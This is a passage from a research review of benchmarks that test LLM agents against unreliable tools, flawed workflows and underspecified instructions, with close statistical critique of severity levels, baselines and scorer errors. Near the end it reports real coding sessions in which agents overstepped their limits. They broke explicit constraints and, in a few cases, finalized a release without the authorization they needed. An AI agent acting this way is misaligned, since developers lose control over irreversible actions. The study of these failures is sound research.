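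Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 percent. The table gives their success rates with faults, in percent. In the "warned" rows, the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering.

| Model | Visible, temporary | Visible, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
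| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With a warning, Claude recovered almost completely from temporary visible errors. The warning also raised Gemini's score on temporary silent errors from 6.8 to 43.3 percent, so an agent could detect many of the false replies if it looked for them.

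*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, with visible errors doing more harm than silent ones. The small model Qwen3-4B passed 6 percent of its retail tasks with server errors and 34 percent with factual errors. The two simulations treat silent errors differently. In Bench2Robust, a silent error changes only the reply, so a refund still goes through even if the agent reads something false about it, whereas a visible error stops the refund. In the tasks that Zhu and colleagues built, the false value feeds into the next step and spoils the rest of the work.

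Bench2Robust also controls what the agent must do to recover. In some episodes the agent can retry the same tool, in others it must switch to an equivalent one, and in the rest no working option remains and it should stop. A visible error never changes the underlying data, so retrying is always safe. Unless a tool is blocked for the whole episode, it never fails more than twice in a row.

Noise lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups, by up to 46.7 points. The standard setting is deliberately severe, with 40 percent of tool calls going wrong. But even at a 5 percent failure rate, Qwen3-4B passed 53 percent of its retail tasks, compared with about 64 percent without noise.

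Better guidance during the test raised Qwen3-4B's score under noise more than training did. Chen and colleagues gave the model a list of substitute tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and estimates of how often each error had been recoverable, which raised its score from 20.1 to 36.9 percent. Training the model to recover, without giving it this information during the test, raised the score only to 26.4 percent.

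### Flawed workflows with unreliable tools

*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) combines unreliable tools with flawed guidance. Its 5,040 tasks use 30 simulated software tools with a base success rate of 80 percent. A call can fail because of invalid input, a failed operation, a timeout, a calculation error or a lack of resources.

The agent has ten turns per task, which limits how many failed calls it can retry. If it makes one call per turn and no mistakes, it will complete a task that needs five successful calls 99 percent of the time, but one that needs eight only 68 percent of the time.

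As a reference condition, Ao and colleagues give the agent a workflow planned to maximize its expected success. They treat each task as a Markov decision process, which describes a problem by its possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The best plan chooses the action with the highest expected value at every step:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R* + *V*(*s*′)]

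Here *V*(*s*) is the value of state *s*, *P* is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*′, and *R* is the reward for that step. For a tool that works 80 percent of the time, the planner weights what follows a success by 0.8 and what follows a failure by 0.2. The reward first favors including the necessary tools, then putting them in an efficient order.

The researchers damaged these workflows in seven ways: steps in the wrong order, misused tools, changed parameters, missing steps, redundant steps, broken logic between steps, and drift from the meaning of the task. The table gives success rates in percent.

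| Model | No workflow | Planned workflow | Flawed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 | 67.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.3 | 60.1 | 20.0 |
| Average | 51.4 | 62.1 | 54.3 |

On average, the flawed workflows had a retained value of

(54.3 − 51.4) / (62.1 − 51.4) ≈ 27%

The models varied widely around this average. GPT-4o-mini kept 68 percent of the benefit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse with a flawed workflow than with none. If all three averages cover the same seven models, the other six together kept about 78 percent, so Gemini accounts for most of the average loss.

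These scores all come from tools with the same base reliability, so they can't show whether bad instructions and unreliable tools make each other worse. Testing this would also require running the planned and flawed workflows with tools that always work. Suppose a flawed workflow alone lowers success from 100 to 80 percent, and unreliable tools alone do the same. If the two problems act independently, 64 percent of tasks (0.8 × 0.8) should succeed when both are present. Only a lower score would mean that they make each other worse.

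Chance failures and wrong guides probably compound, since frequent chance failures make it harder to recognize that a guide is wrong. Researchers have begun to build tests that include both. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats reworded instructions and tool faults as separate dimensions, which suits the question of whether such problems compound. *DuMateBench* (2026) combines missing information, unstable conditions and noise in tasks drawn from real user sessions. This is closer to ordinary use, but a combined score doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

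### A game with noise everywhere

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines many disturbances in one game. On a square grid, the agent must collect three pieces of a key and open a door, but it can see only the 5 by 5 tiles around it. In each game, the chance of misreading a tile is between 0 and 20 percent, and the chance of a failed move is between 0 and 10 percent. Conditions change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another place. After 100 steps its abilities drift, so its moves may fail more often and looking around may use more energy.

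Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table gives the percentage it won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasize that the ranking changes with the size of the grid. Much of this variation could be chance, since a score of 40 percent over 50 games has a standard error of about seven points. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 12-point lead over GPT-5.2 on the largest grid is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference if their games were independent.

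The main results also lack a baseline without the disturbances, so they don't show how many games the models lost because of the noise. The drift probably had little effect on the games the models won, because it begins at step 100 and, apart from Qwen3's single victory, winning games took between 23 and 85 steps on average.

A failed move does little harm by itself in this game, because the agent reads that it slipped and can move again. Even at a failure rate of 10 percent, the agent needs only about 56 attempts to make 50 successful moves. The greater danger is that the extra steps give hazards more time to spread.

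The researchers varied one disturbance at a time with the others off. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won more often with moderate misreading than with none, and it won nearly every game when teleporting every ten steps. They suggest that teleporting could help an agent explore. But each setting had only five games, so one game changes the score by 20 points, and these patterns could easily be luck.

### Training agents on noise

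If agents handle noise badly because they trained without it, adding noise during training should help. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NoisyAgent. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards.

The model makes 64 attempts at each task, and up to half of them contain noise. Training starts without any. When the model's success rate with a type of noise comes within five points of its rate without it, the program makes that noise harder and more frequent. Each attempt gets a score relative to others at the same task:

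advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The clean and noisy attempts form separate groups. Otherwise, a sensible attempt that failed because of a broken tool would count as bad compared with attempts in which every tool worked.

The table gives average success rates (%) over six groups of tasks, calculated from the published scores. Ordinary training uses GSPO, the reinforcement-learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

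| Model | Training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 28.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 35.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Ordinary training accounts for more than half of the improvement under noise. NoisyAgent added about four to five points with noise and one to two points without it, so the added robustness didn't reduce normal performance.

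Training worked best when it mixed clean and noisy attempts. On delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5 percent under noise with the full method and 16.0 percent after training without noise. When every training attempt contained noise, it scored 13.3 percent, close to the untrained model's 11.8. Raising the difficulty gradually mattered much less, since training with a fixed level of noise still gave 20.0 percent.

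These results don't establish that the gains carry over to new kinds of noise. The noisy test was AgentNoiseBench, which shares several researchers with NoisyAgent. Its tasks and examples of noise were new to the model, but most of the noise fell into categories used in training, such as contradictory requests, failed calls and truncated replies. AgentNoiseBench also includes categories that were not used in training, such as changes of topic and questions that probe the agent's limits, but the main results don't score them separately.

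Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (*AgentRobustBench*, 2026) provide a better test of transfer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on typing errors, reworded requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but never on tools that failed while running. When they made the first tool call fail, this model's score fell by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for an otherwise similar model with ordinary training. Training on other kinds of noise therefore reduced the drop by about 27 percent.

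The noise-trained model did better because it was more likely to make another call after one failed. Of the 1,194 tests with a failed call, the ordinary model stopped without making another in 380, compared with about 240 for the noise-trained model. The noise-trained model made slightly more wrong calls but had fewer failures overall, 702 compared with 808.

However, this benchmark always rewards persistence. The agent earns full credit by repeating the correct call, even after an error such as a refused login, which a second attempt would seldom fix in practice. A model that learned only to keep trying would score well on this benchmark but do badly when a tool is permanently down or repeating an action does harm.

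A second experiment also found only partial transfer between kinds of noise. Training on noisy requests and duplicate tools raised accuracy on tasks with misleading tool descriptions from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. A training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3 percent, so training without them achieved a little over a third of that gain.

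## How severity levels are chosen and checked

A benchmark with several levels of damage can show how much an agent tolerates before it starts to fail, but only if the levels run from mild to severe. Designers have ordered them in four ways, each with its own assumption.

| Basis for the levels | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's judgment | Missing crops as an easy disturbance, novice errors as a hard one | What looks harder to a person is harder for an agent |
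| The amount removed | A quarter or half of the steps in a guide | The pieces matter about equally |
| Agents' results | Deletions after which every attempt failed | A few attempts are enough to judge a deletion, and other agents would react similarly |
| The size or difficulty of the task | The same wrong directions on a larger map | The flaw itself does more harm there, beyond the extra difficulty of the task |

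### Levels ordered by judgment

UnderSpecBench's 32 prompts per task and RoboFollow's four levels are both based on the designers' view of what should be harder. Fu and colleagues describe the disruptions in MIRAGE's kitchen as ranging from simple ones, such as missing crops, to more challenging ones, such as a novice cook's mistakes. But on average, these two were about equally hard for the five models, and which was harder depended on the model.

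The dungeon game has a more reliable scale. One shortened version of the full plan lists the materials for each level but leaves out the places, and another gives only a single list of materials for the whole dungeon. The table shows the percentage of games each model won.

| Guide | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 70 | 46 | 45 | 44 | 69 |
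| Materials for each level | 62 | 28 | 27 | 4 | 49 |
| One list for the dungeon | 42 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| None | 16 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

No model scores higher at any step down the table. The order holds because each version contains all the information in the one below it. A missing crop and an oversalted dish aren't related in this way, so only testing can show which is harder.

### Counting the missing steps

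For MIRAGE's Reddit tasks, Fu and colleagues left out 0, 25, 50 or 100 percent of the guide's steps, chosen at random. The success rate was 86.67 percent with every step and 11.43 percent with none. It fell sharply as more steps were left out, although the agent sometimes did worse with half of the steps missing than with no guide.

If half a guide can be worse than none, levels that remove more of the guide aren't always harder. An agent without a guide makes its own plan, but one with half a guide may try to follow the next listed step on a page where it makes no sense. The agent scored only 11.43 percent without a guide, though, so half a guide could lower the score by at most about 11 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that degraded guidance often does more harm than good, which is too strong for milder damage, since the agent still succeeded 37 percent of the time with one step missing.

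Counting steps is a poor measure of severity because some steps matter far more than others. One of MIRAGE's guides for GitLab has five steps: type a project's name into a filter, open the project, click "Issues," click a particular "Edit" link, and submit the answer. Deleting any one step removes 20 percent of the guide. Without the filter step, the agent can probably still find the project in the list, but without the "Issues" step, the next instruction refers to a link that may not be on the page. Another example has four instructions to scroll down, and losing one would hardly matter. The effect of skipping a quarter of the steps therefore depends on how many trivial steps the guides contain.

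### One or two missing details

LHAW sets severity by counting pieces of information instead of steps. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5 percent of the prompts with one segment deleted and 38.7 percent of those with two. The other four models' scores fell by only 4 to 14 points.

The percentages are consistent with 38 prompts with one deletion and 62 with two. With groups of that size, Opus 4.5's drop is about 2.2 standard errors, and none of the other four reaches 1.96. The two groups also contain different tasks, because the final set Pu and colleagues released has only one damaged prompt per MCP-Atlas task. The tasks with two deletions may have been harder. Testing each task with one detail removed, and again with a second also removed, would avoid this problem.

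LHAW's priority score, criticality × (1 − guessability), is higher for details that matter and that an agent can't work out. In the payroll task, the required output name scores 1. The names of the two input files score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 each, because an agent could find the files by listing the folder.

Deleting both input names is twice as severe as deleting the output name if a designer counts the deletions, but equally severe if the designer adds up the priority scores. The sum probably still overstates the harm of losing both input names, because it treats each gap as a separate problem, while an agent that lists the folder will find both files at once.

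The score is also coarse, because ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 can only produce scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A missing detail that is fatal but easy to find gets the same 0.5 as a detail that is impossible to guess but would only make the result somewhat worse. The agent should look for the fatal detail, but it may reasonably do without the other.

A language model predicts the ratings, and Pu and colleagues use them only to choose what to delete. They then run agents on the altered tasks. For 69 of the 233 deletions in TheAgentCompany's tasks, an agent still succeeded at least once in three attempts.

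### Prompts ordered by detail

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, built PartialOrderEval, a finer scale for programming problems. For each problem, GPT-4.1 wrote a very detailed description from a correct solution. The researchers then made shorter versions by having a model summarize the description in 10 to 200 words, keeping a random share of its paragraphs, or cutting out a continuous block of sentences. Each problem has 41 prompts, including the full description and a version with no description.

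Each level of paragraph or sentence removal has four versions with different parts missing. Averaging over them reduces the problem of unequal steps, since one unlucky cut no longer determines the result. But the random selections aren't nested, so a version with 40 percent of the paragraphs might include a vital one that a version with 60 percent lacks.

More detailed problem descriptions usually raised scores. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0 percent of the problems with no description, 79.9 percent with a 50-word summary and 92.1 percent with a 200-word summary. With the full description, its score fell to 86.0 percent. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may be redundant or confusing. The drop is ten problems out of 164, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so it could also be chance.

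The same study is one of the few to test whether a given kind of damage does more harm on harder tasks. ParEval has 60 scientific problems to solve in ordinary C++ and another 60 that require OpenMP, a tool for running code on several processor cores at once. The table gives Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's success rates in percent.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, ordinary C++ | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
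| Full description | 86.0 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| A fifth of paragraphs removed | 74.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| Benchmark's original prompt | 86.6 | 80.0 | 66.7 |

Removing a fifth of the paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 5 points in ordinary C++ and 20 points in OpenMP. The model did almost equally well on both with full descriptions, so the same cut was about four times as harmful on the harder OpenMP problems. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers prepared the prompts. They edited or regenerated 19 of the OpenMP descriptions, but only six of the ordinary C++ ones, until the model reached a target success rate. The OpenMP descriptions may therefore suit this model unusually well, which would make any cut look more harmful.

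The table's last row raises a problem for every test of damaged instructions, because the size of the drop depends on which prompt counts as complete. The model scores 30 points lower on ParEval's original OpenMP prompt than on the full description, although nobody damaged the original. The full description contains guidance as well as the goal, because it explains the solution step by step. When Zi and colleagues had a model classify the contents of the summaries, nearly all stated the goal, whatever their length. Longer summaries more often included input and output formats, unusual cases and a breakdown of the steps, so shortening a prompt on this scale removes mostly guidance. The researchers didn't remove these kinds of detail one at a time, so it isn't clear which helped.

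### The same flaw in a larger world

MIRAGE could provide a similar test with larger maps, deeper dungeons and orders of several dishes. Fu and colleagues propose all three, but their navigation results come only from 12-by-12-tile maps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied the size of their noisy grid game, but their main results lack a noise-free baseline for each size, so the harm done by the noise can't be separated from the difficulty of a larger grid.

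Four scores would separate the two effects. If *R* is the score with good instructions and *D* the score with damaged ones, then

extra harm = (*R* − *D* in the large world) − (*R* − *D* in the small world)

For the two kinds of ParEval problem, this gives 20 − 5 = 15 points. Without the two *R* scores, a low score on a large map could just mean that large maps are hard.

### Labels based on agents' results

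Another approach is to run agents on a damaged task and let the results determine its level. AgentNoiseBench does this when its designers tune the noise to lower a strong agent's score. LHAW gives each damaged prompt a label based on several attempts, usually three:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts end differently.
- Benign: every attempt succeeds and ends in the same way.

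To compare endings, Pu and colleagues record which of the task's checks each attempt passed.

Three failures can't establish that the missing information is essential. An agent with a 30 percent chance of success on each attempt fails three times in a row about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). The table shows how likely each label is for different chances of success. It assumes independent attempts and treats all successes as the same ending.

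| Agent's chance of success | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| 70% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |

If an agent solves a task in 30 percent of attempts, it takes nine attempts to keep the risk of wrongly calling the task outcome-critical to at most 5 percent. Running three attempts with each of several agents would also help, because a solution by any of them proves the task is possible.

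Agreement between attempts is also weak evidence that a prompt is complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on vague problem descriptions. On average, their answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the original descriptions, but on a large share of the problems, a model settled on one interpretation and gave no sign that anything was missing. LHAW labels a prompt benign if an agent makes the same lucky guess three times, though another agent might guess differently.

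When an agent makes the same wrong guess three times, the results look the same as when a deletion has turned the prompt into a different, valid task. A language model therefore judges whether the attempts completed the task as worded, without assuming anything the prompt doesn't state. Pu and colleagues discard the deletion if they did, which removed 18 of the 233 deletions from TheAgentCompany's tasks. If the judge is too lenient, it will also discard some confident wrong guesses, which are among the most useful cases for testing how agents handle missing information.

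### What the labels capture

LHAW's labels predict how other agents perform. The table gives the average pass@3, in percent, first with the original prompt and then with the damaged prompt and nobody to ask.

| Label | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95 → 10 | 52 → 7 | 83 → 28 |
| Divergent | 97 → 65 | 67 → 42 | 90 → 90 |
| Benign | 97 → 94 | 96 → 80 | 96 → 96 |

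On MCP-Atlas, the tasks in the three severity groups were about equally easy before anything was deleted, so the later differences are good evidence that some deletions mattered more than others. On TheAgentCompany, agents with full instructions completed the tasks behind the outcome-critical prompts only about half the time, compared with 96 percent for the benign ones, so the outcome-critical label partly identifies tasks that were already hard.

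Because agents rarely completed TheAgentCompany's tasks, Pu and colleagues accepted tasks on which the reference models passed at least half of the checks on average. On four of the 13 tasks they chose, no reference model ever succeeded with the full prompt. If agents can't complete a task even with all the information, nearly any deletion from its prompt will look outcome-critical.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the outcome-critical label depends heavily on the agent. Without help, GPT-5.2 solved none of the prompts with this label, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 26 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 39 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45 percent. The missing information was evidently not essential for some of these tasks.

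### Baselines that are too high

Choosing tasks by their results also affects the reference condition. Suppose that a benchmark keeps a task only if an agent solves it at least once in three attempts, and then reports those same attempts as the baseline. Every task it keeps has a baseline of 100 percent. But if the agent's true chance of success on each attempt is 40 percent, its expected score on a fresh set of three attempts is only

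1 − (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 78%

The score would fall by 22 points even if the instructions stayed the same. This is regression to the mean. A task that passed the filter partly through luck will probably have less luck next time.

In LHAW, this affects the perfect MCP-Atlas baselines of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three had solved at least once. The filter didn't use Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, whose baselines are 87 and 93 percent. Those two scores may still be higher than usual, because tasks that three other models can solve tend to be easy, but neither model's own lucky runs affected which tasks were kept.

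The researchers used the same rule for SWE-Bench Pro, this time with GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their baselines are 88, 96 and 93 percent rather than 100, so they presumably come from new attempts. If so, the models lost about eight points on average when they repeated tasks they had already solved, even with undamaged prompts.

An equal correction on MCP-Atlas would lower Opus 4.5's baseline from 100 to 92 percent and its loss from 53 to 45 points. The 31 points it regained by asking questions would then be 69 percent of the loss instead of 58 percent. Missing information may therefore have done less harm, and asking questions may have helped more, than the published figures suggest.

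TheAgentCompany's baselines should be less inflated because its rule averages the checks passed by several models instead of requiring each model to succeed once. Huang and colleagues compare each AM-Bench pairing with its own results under full instructions. Those results average 76.5 percent, so the comparison doesn't depend on agents solving everything when the instructions are complete.

The labels can introduce the opposite error into the damaged scores. Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of success with or without the missing detail. It will still fail all three attempts on the damaged prompt about 22 percent of the time. If a benchmark uses those attempts both to label the prompt and to report results, the task's score can fall from 100 percent to zero even though the deletion had no effect. A benchmark can avoid both errors by choosing and labeling tasks with one set of runs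 and measuring performance with another.

### Quotas for each label

A benchmark's average drop also depends on how many prompts of each kind its designers include. Pu and colleagues made 666 damaged prompts from 222 MCP-Atlas tasks, then sampled 100 to get 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign ones. Opus 4.5 solved 14, 73 and 90 percent of these groups, so its overall score without help is

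0.50 × 14 + 0.30 × 73 + 0.20 × 90 ≈ 47%

The next table shows what the same agent would score if only the mix changed. The drops use the published baseline of 100 percent.

| Mix (outcome-critical / divergent / benign) | Score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas quotas (50 / 30 / 20) | 47% | 53 |
| SWE-Bench Pro quotas (31 / 34 / 35) | 61% | 39 |
| Deletions from TheAgentCompany before sampling (68 / 25 / 7) | 34% | 66 |

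The drop ranges from 39 to 66 points across the three mixes, although the agent and its results within each group stay the same. None of the mixes represents ordinary requests, so the average drop does not estimate how much people lose by leaving details out. The quotas are still reasonable for testing whether agents ask good questions, because mostly benign prompts would give them little reason to ask.

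Quotas also affect comparisons between benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent of the damaged prompts on SWE-Bench Pro and 39 percent on MCP-Atlas, a gap of 40 points. If SWE-Bench Pro had the same mix of labels as MCP-Atlas, the model's score there would be about 69 percent and the gap about 30 points. About a quarter of the apparent difference between repairing software and using office tools therefore comes from the quotas. Pu and colleagues report a separate score for each label in their appendix, so readers can recalculate the overall score for a different mix.

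### Checking that a solution exists

A severe level is informative only if the damaged task is still fair. For MIRAGE's village, Fu and colleagues use breadth-first search, which starts at one tile and examines the tiles one step away, then two steps away, and so on until it reaches the destination. The program turns the resulting shortest route into directions. After adding a construction site, it checks again that a route exists. The map has only 144 tiles, so the check is fast and certain.

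The search uses the whole map, but the agent sees only nine tiles at a time, so an agent with wrong directions might run out of steps before finding a route that exists. In the dungeon, a planner confirms that the agent can carry the materials for the right weapon, and the starting health includes a small margin for mistakes. Both calculations assume a well-informed player, but a player with a false recipe may need to carry more items or fight with a worse weapon. A stronger check would run a simple search program with the agent's limited view and the damaged guide, and count the steps it needs.

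Software can't easily check whether a reworded instruction still means the same thing, so people have to read it. In MIRAGE's web tasks, a language model rewrote many of the guides, and some of its versions contained noise or invented details. Annotators therefore read the steps and rewrote them to produce a clean version of each guide. Without that review, a guide meant to be vague could also be false, and a low score might come from either flaw. The researchers themselves annotated the original web demonstrations. People who know the intended answer may overlook an ambiguity that would confuse a newcomer, so outside readers could check the guides more independently.

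### When the instruction and the scorer disagree

A solvable task with a clear instruction is still a poor test if the scoring program checks for a different outcome. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-BenchForge*, found such a case while building household tasks with an automated system. The agent was instructed to put a heated apple on the dining table, and a sliced potato, an egg and a butter knife on the counter. The scoring program instead required the apple on the counter and the other three items on the dining table.

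GPT-5.5 followed the instruction without making an invalid move, but it could not pass because of an error in the scorer. An ordinary results table would have shown this as the agent's failure. The researchers found the error by extracting a list of goals from the instruction and comparing it with the scorer's list. They corrected the scorer and discarded the old sample solution and results.

In another task, the whole instruction was "Test Bed." To pass, the agent had to pick up a book and put it on the bed. The instruction was a leftover placeholder, though it could be mistaken for an extremely underspecified instruction. The task was also grouped with the long tasks, although it had only one part. The error would therefore have distorted both the score and the difficulty level.

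When a benchmark compares good and damaged instructions, a benchmark error that affects both versions equally may go unnoticed. The agent fails both, so its score doesn't drop and the task appears robust. An error introduced by the edit is more misleading, because the resulting failure is counted as harm from bad instructions. Designers therefore need to check for errors again after every edit.

Jiang and colleagues also test that each scorer passes a correct solution every time and fails incomplete or incorrect ones. This catches scorers that are too strict or too lenient. The test can still miss a mismatch like the one with the apple if the sample solution comes from the scorer's list of goals, because that solution would pass without following the instruction. To avoid this, someone has to derive the solution from the instruction alone.

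Checking and repairing items during construction raised the share that met all the requirements from 62.4 to 93.7 percent across the team's six sets of questions about images and robot recordings. The requirements are the system's own, but ten human reviewers also gave the checked items higher quality scores, at 91 compared with 68.

In a human baseline test, people completed 215 of the final 220 household tasks (97.7 percent), so at most five can be impossible. GPT-5.5 completed 83.2 percent. Designers can therefore be fairly confident that most of an agent's failures don't come from broken tasks. To rule out errors introduced by the damage, they would also need to have people attempt the damaged version of each task.

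## Evidence from real users, robots and deployed agents

A benchmark with solvable tasks and a reliable scorer can still test agents on flaws that rarely appear in people's instructions. To learn how well its results apply to ordinary use, researchers need outside evidence, such as logs of real requests, conversations with real people, trials on physical robots and incident reports.

### What developers leave out

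For *RealSWE*, researchers at Sungkyunkwan University started from more than 6,000 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request in each session and removed small talk, text from other tools and pasted model output, which left 718 requests for programming work. They compared these with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, whose descriptions come from GitHub issues.

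The researchers checked bug reports for five kinds of information: the problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the problem, the software environment, and anything else, such as a link. They checked feature requests for the feature, the motivation, and anything else. In 88 percent of the real requests, developers described only the problem or feature, sometimes with an extra such as a link. Only 7 percent of the benchmark tasks gave so little information. Just 5 percent of the real requests included the desired behavior or the motivation.

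Deleting information therefore resembles what developers do. There is less evidence that some other kinds of artificial damage are realistic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of coding sessions, initially had a separate category for inconsistent instructions, but merged it into another because it covered only 0.11 percent of the breakdowns found. Contradictory requests were the most harmful user noise in AgentNoiseBench, but they seem to cause few of the problems in real coding sessions. We can't tell from coding logs how often people in other kinds of work follow an outdated manual or a recipe for the wrong dish.

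A sparse request can also be complete. The analysis covers only the text of the first message, so it misses anything the developer had already written in a project file or added later. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median session has three user messages in code editors and five in Claude Code.

### How much the omissions cost

*RealSWE* rewrote 381 of the benchmark tasks to match real requests in content and tone, leaving the code and tests unchanged. Seven models attempted each version three times. Their average success rate fell from 46.8 percent on the original tasks to 40.4 percent on the rewritten ones. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points).

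Most of the harm came from omitting the desired behavior. In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers removed the parts of each bug report one at a time. Removing the extras, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, and then removing the desired behavior lowered them by another 8.0. A report that an export skips empty rows, for example, doesn't specify whether the program should include those rows or warn the user about them. For new features, removing the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but the drop was significant for only one of the four models. Rewriting a formal description in casual language, with the same information, had no significant effect on any model.

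These results agree with LHAW, where missing goals also did the most harm in software tasks. But LHAW's deletions lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 14 to 24 points, on average about three times as much as the realistic rewrites did. Part of the difference comes from LHAW's use of pass@3. Another part probably comes from how LHAW selected its deletions, because it set a quota for ones that had already made agents fail.

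The 6.4-point drop isn't an estimate of the loss in everyday use either. The researchers could use only tasks whose original descriptions contained every kind of information, and people may write such long descriptions mainly for complicated problems. A developer who types one line may have a simple job in mind, so attaching one-line requests to complicated jobs could exaggerate the harm. The researchers also didn't test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and the agents couldn't ask anyone for clarification.

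The paper reports that realistic requests can change how models rank. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. The paper gives the shift between the two as 3.7 points and calls it significant. But in its results table, MiMo went from 1.0 point behind to 0.5 points ahead, a shift of only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

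Researchers can avoid rewriting by building tasks directly from recorded sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this with 89 sessions and simulates the users who took part in them. These sessions are still a selected group, chosen with filters that include at least ten GitHub stars for the project, a minimum share of code written by the agent, and a check that a new agent could redo the work from the starting files. The developer wrote in English in 82 of the 89 sessions.

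### Where real sessions go wrong

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

The model attributed 15 percent of the episodes to an underspecified instruction. In one case, a developer who wanted separate pages asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. The model attributed another 36 percent to an agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In 27 percent, the cause was unclear from the log. These shares are approximate because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72 percent of the time.

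Better instructions would therefore prevent only some of the problems developers complain about. In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint, for example by turning a small database change into a full migration. AM-Bench's agents followed the rules in 98.7 percent of runs with full instructions. The two figures are compatible because Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which something had gone wrong. But an agent could do well on AM-Bench's short lists of prohibitions and still frustrate developers who give it many constraints over a long session.

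Most episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.5 percent of them, the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.4 percent the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions:

11 / 20,574 ≈ 0.05%

In most of these 11 cases, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation. Missing information was apparently not the main problem.

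This rate applies to developers who published their logs, and it depends on their supervision of the agent. In 91 percent of the breakdowns that were visibly resolved, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back. The logs also omit damage that a developer repaired without mentioning it or discovered after the session. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 percent of a sample, so the count of 11 is also uncertain.

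### Real people and simulated users

Many benchmarks use a language model to play the user, including most of those that let an agent ask questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

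The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, scoring as high as 77.8 percent. That 14-point gap is the largest among many simulators, so the typical gap is smaller.

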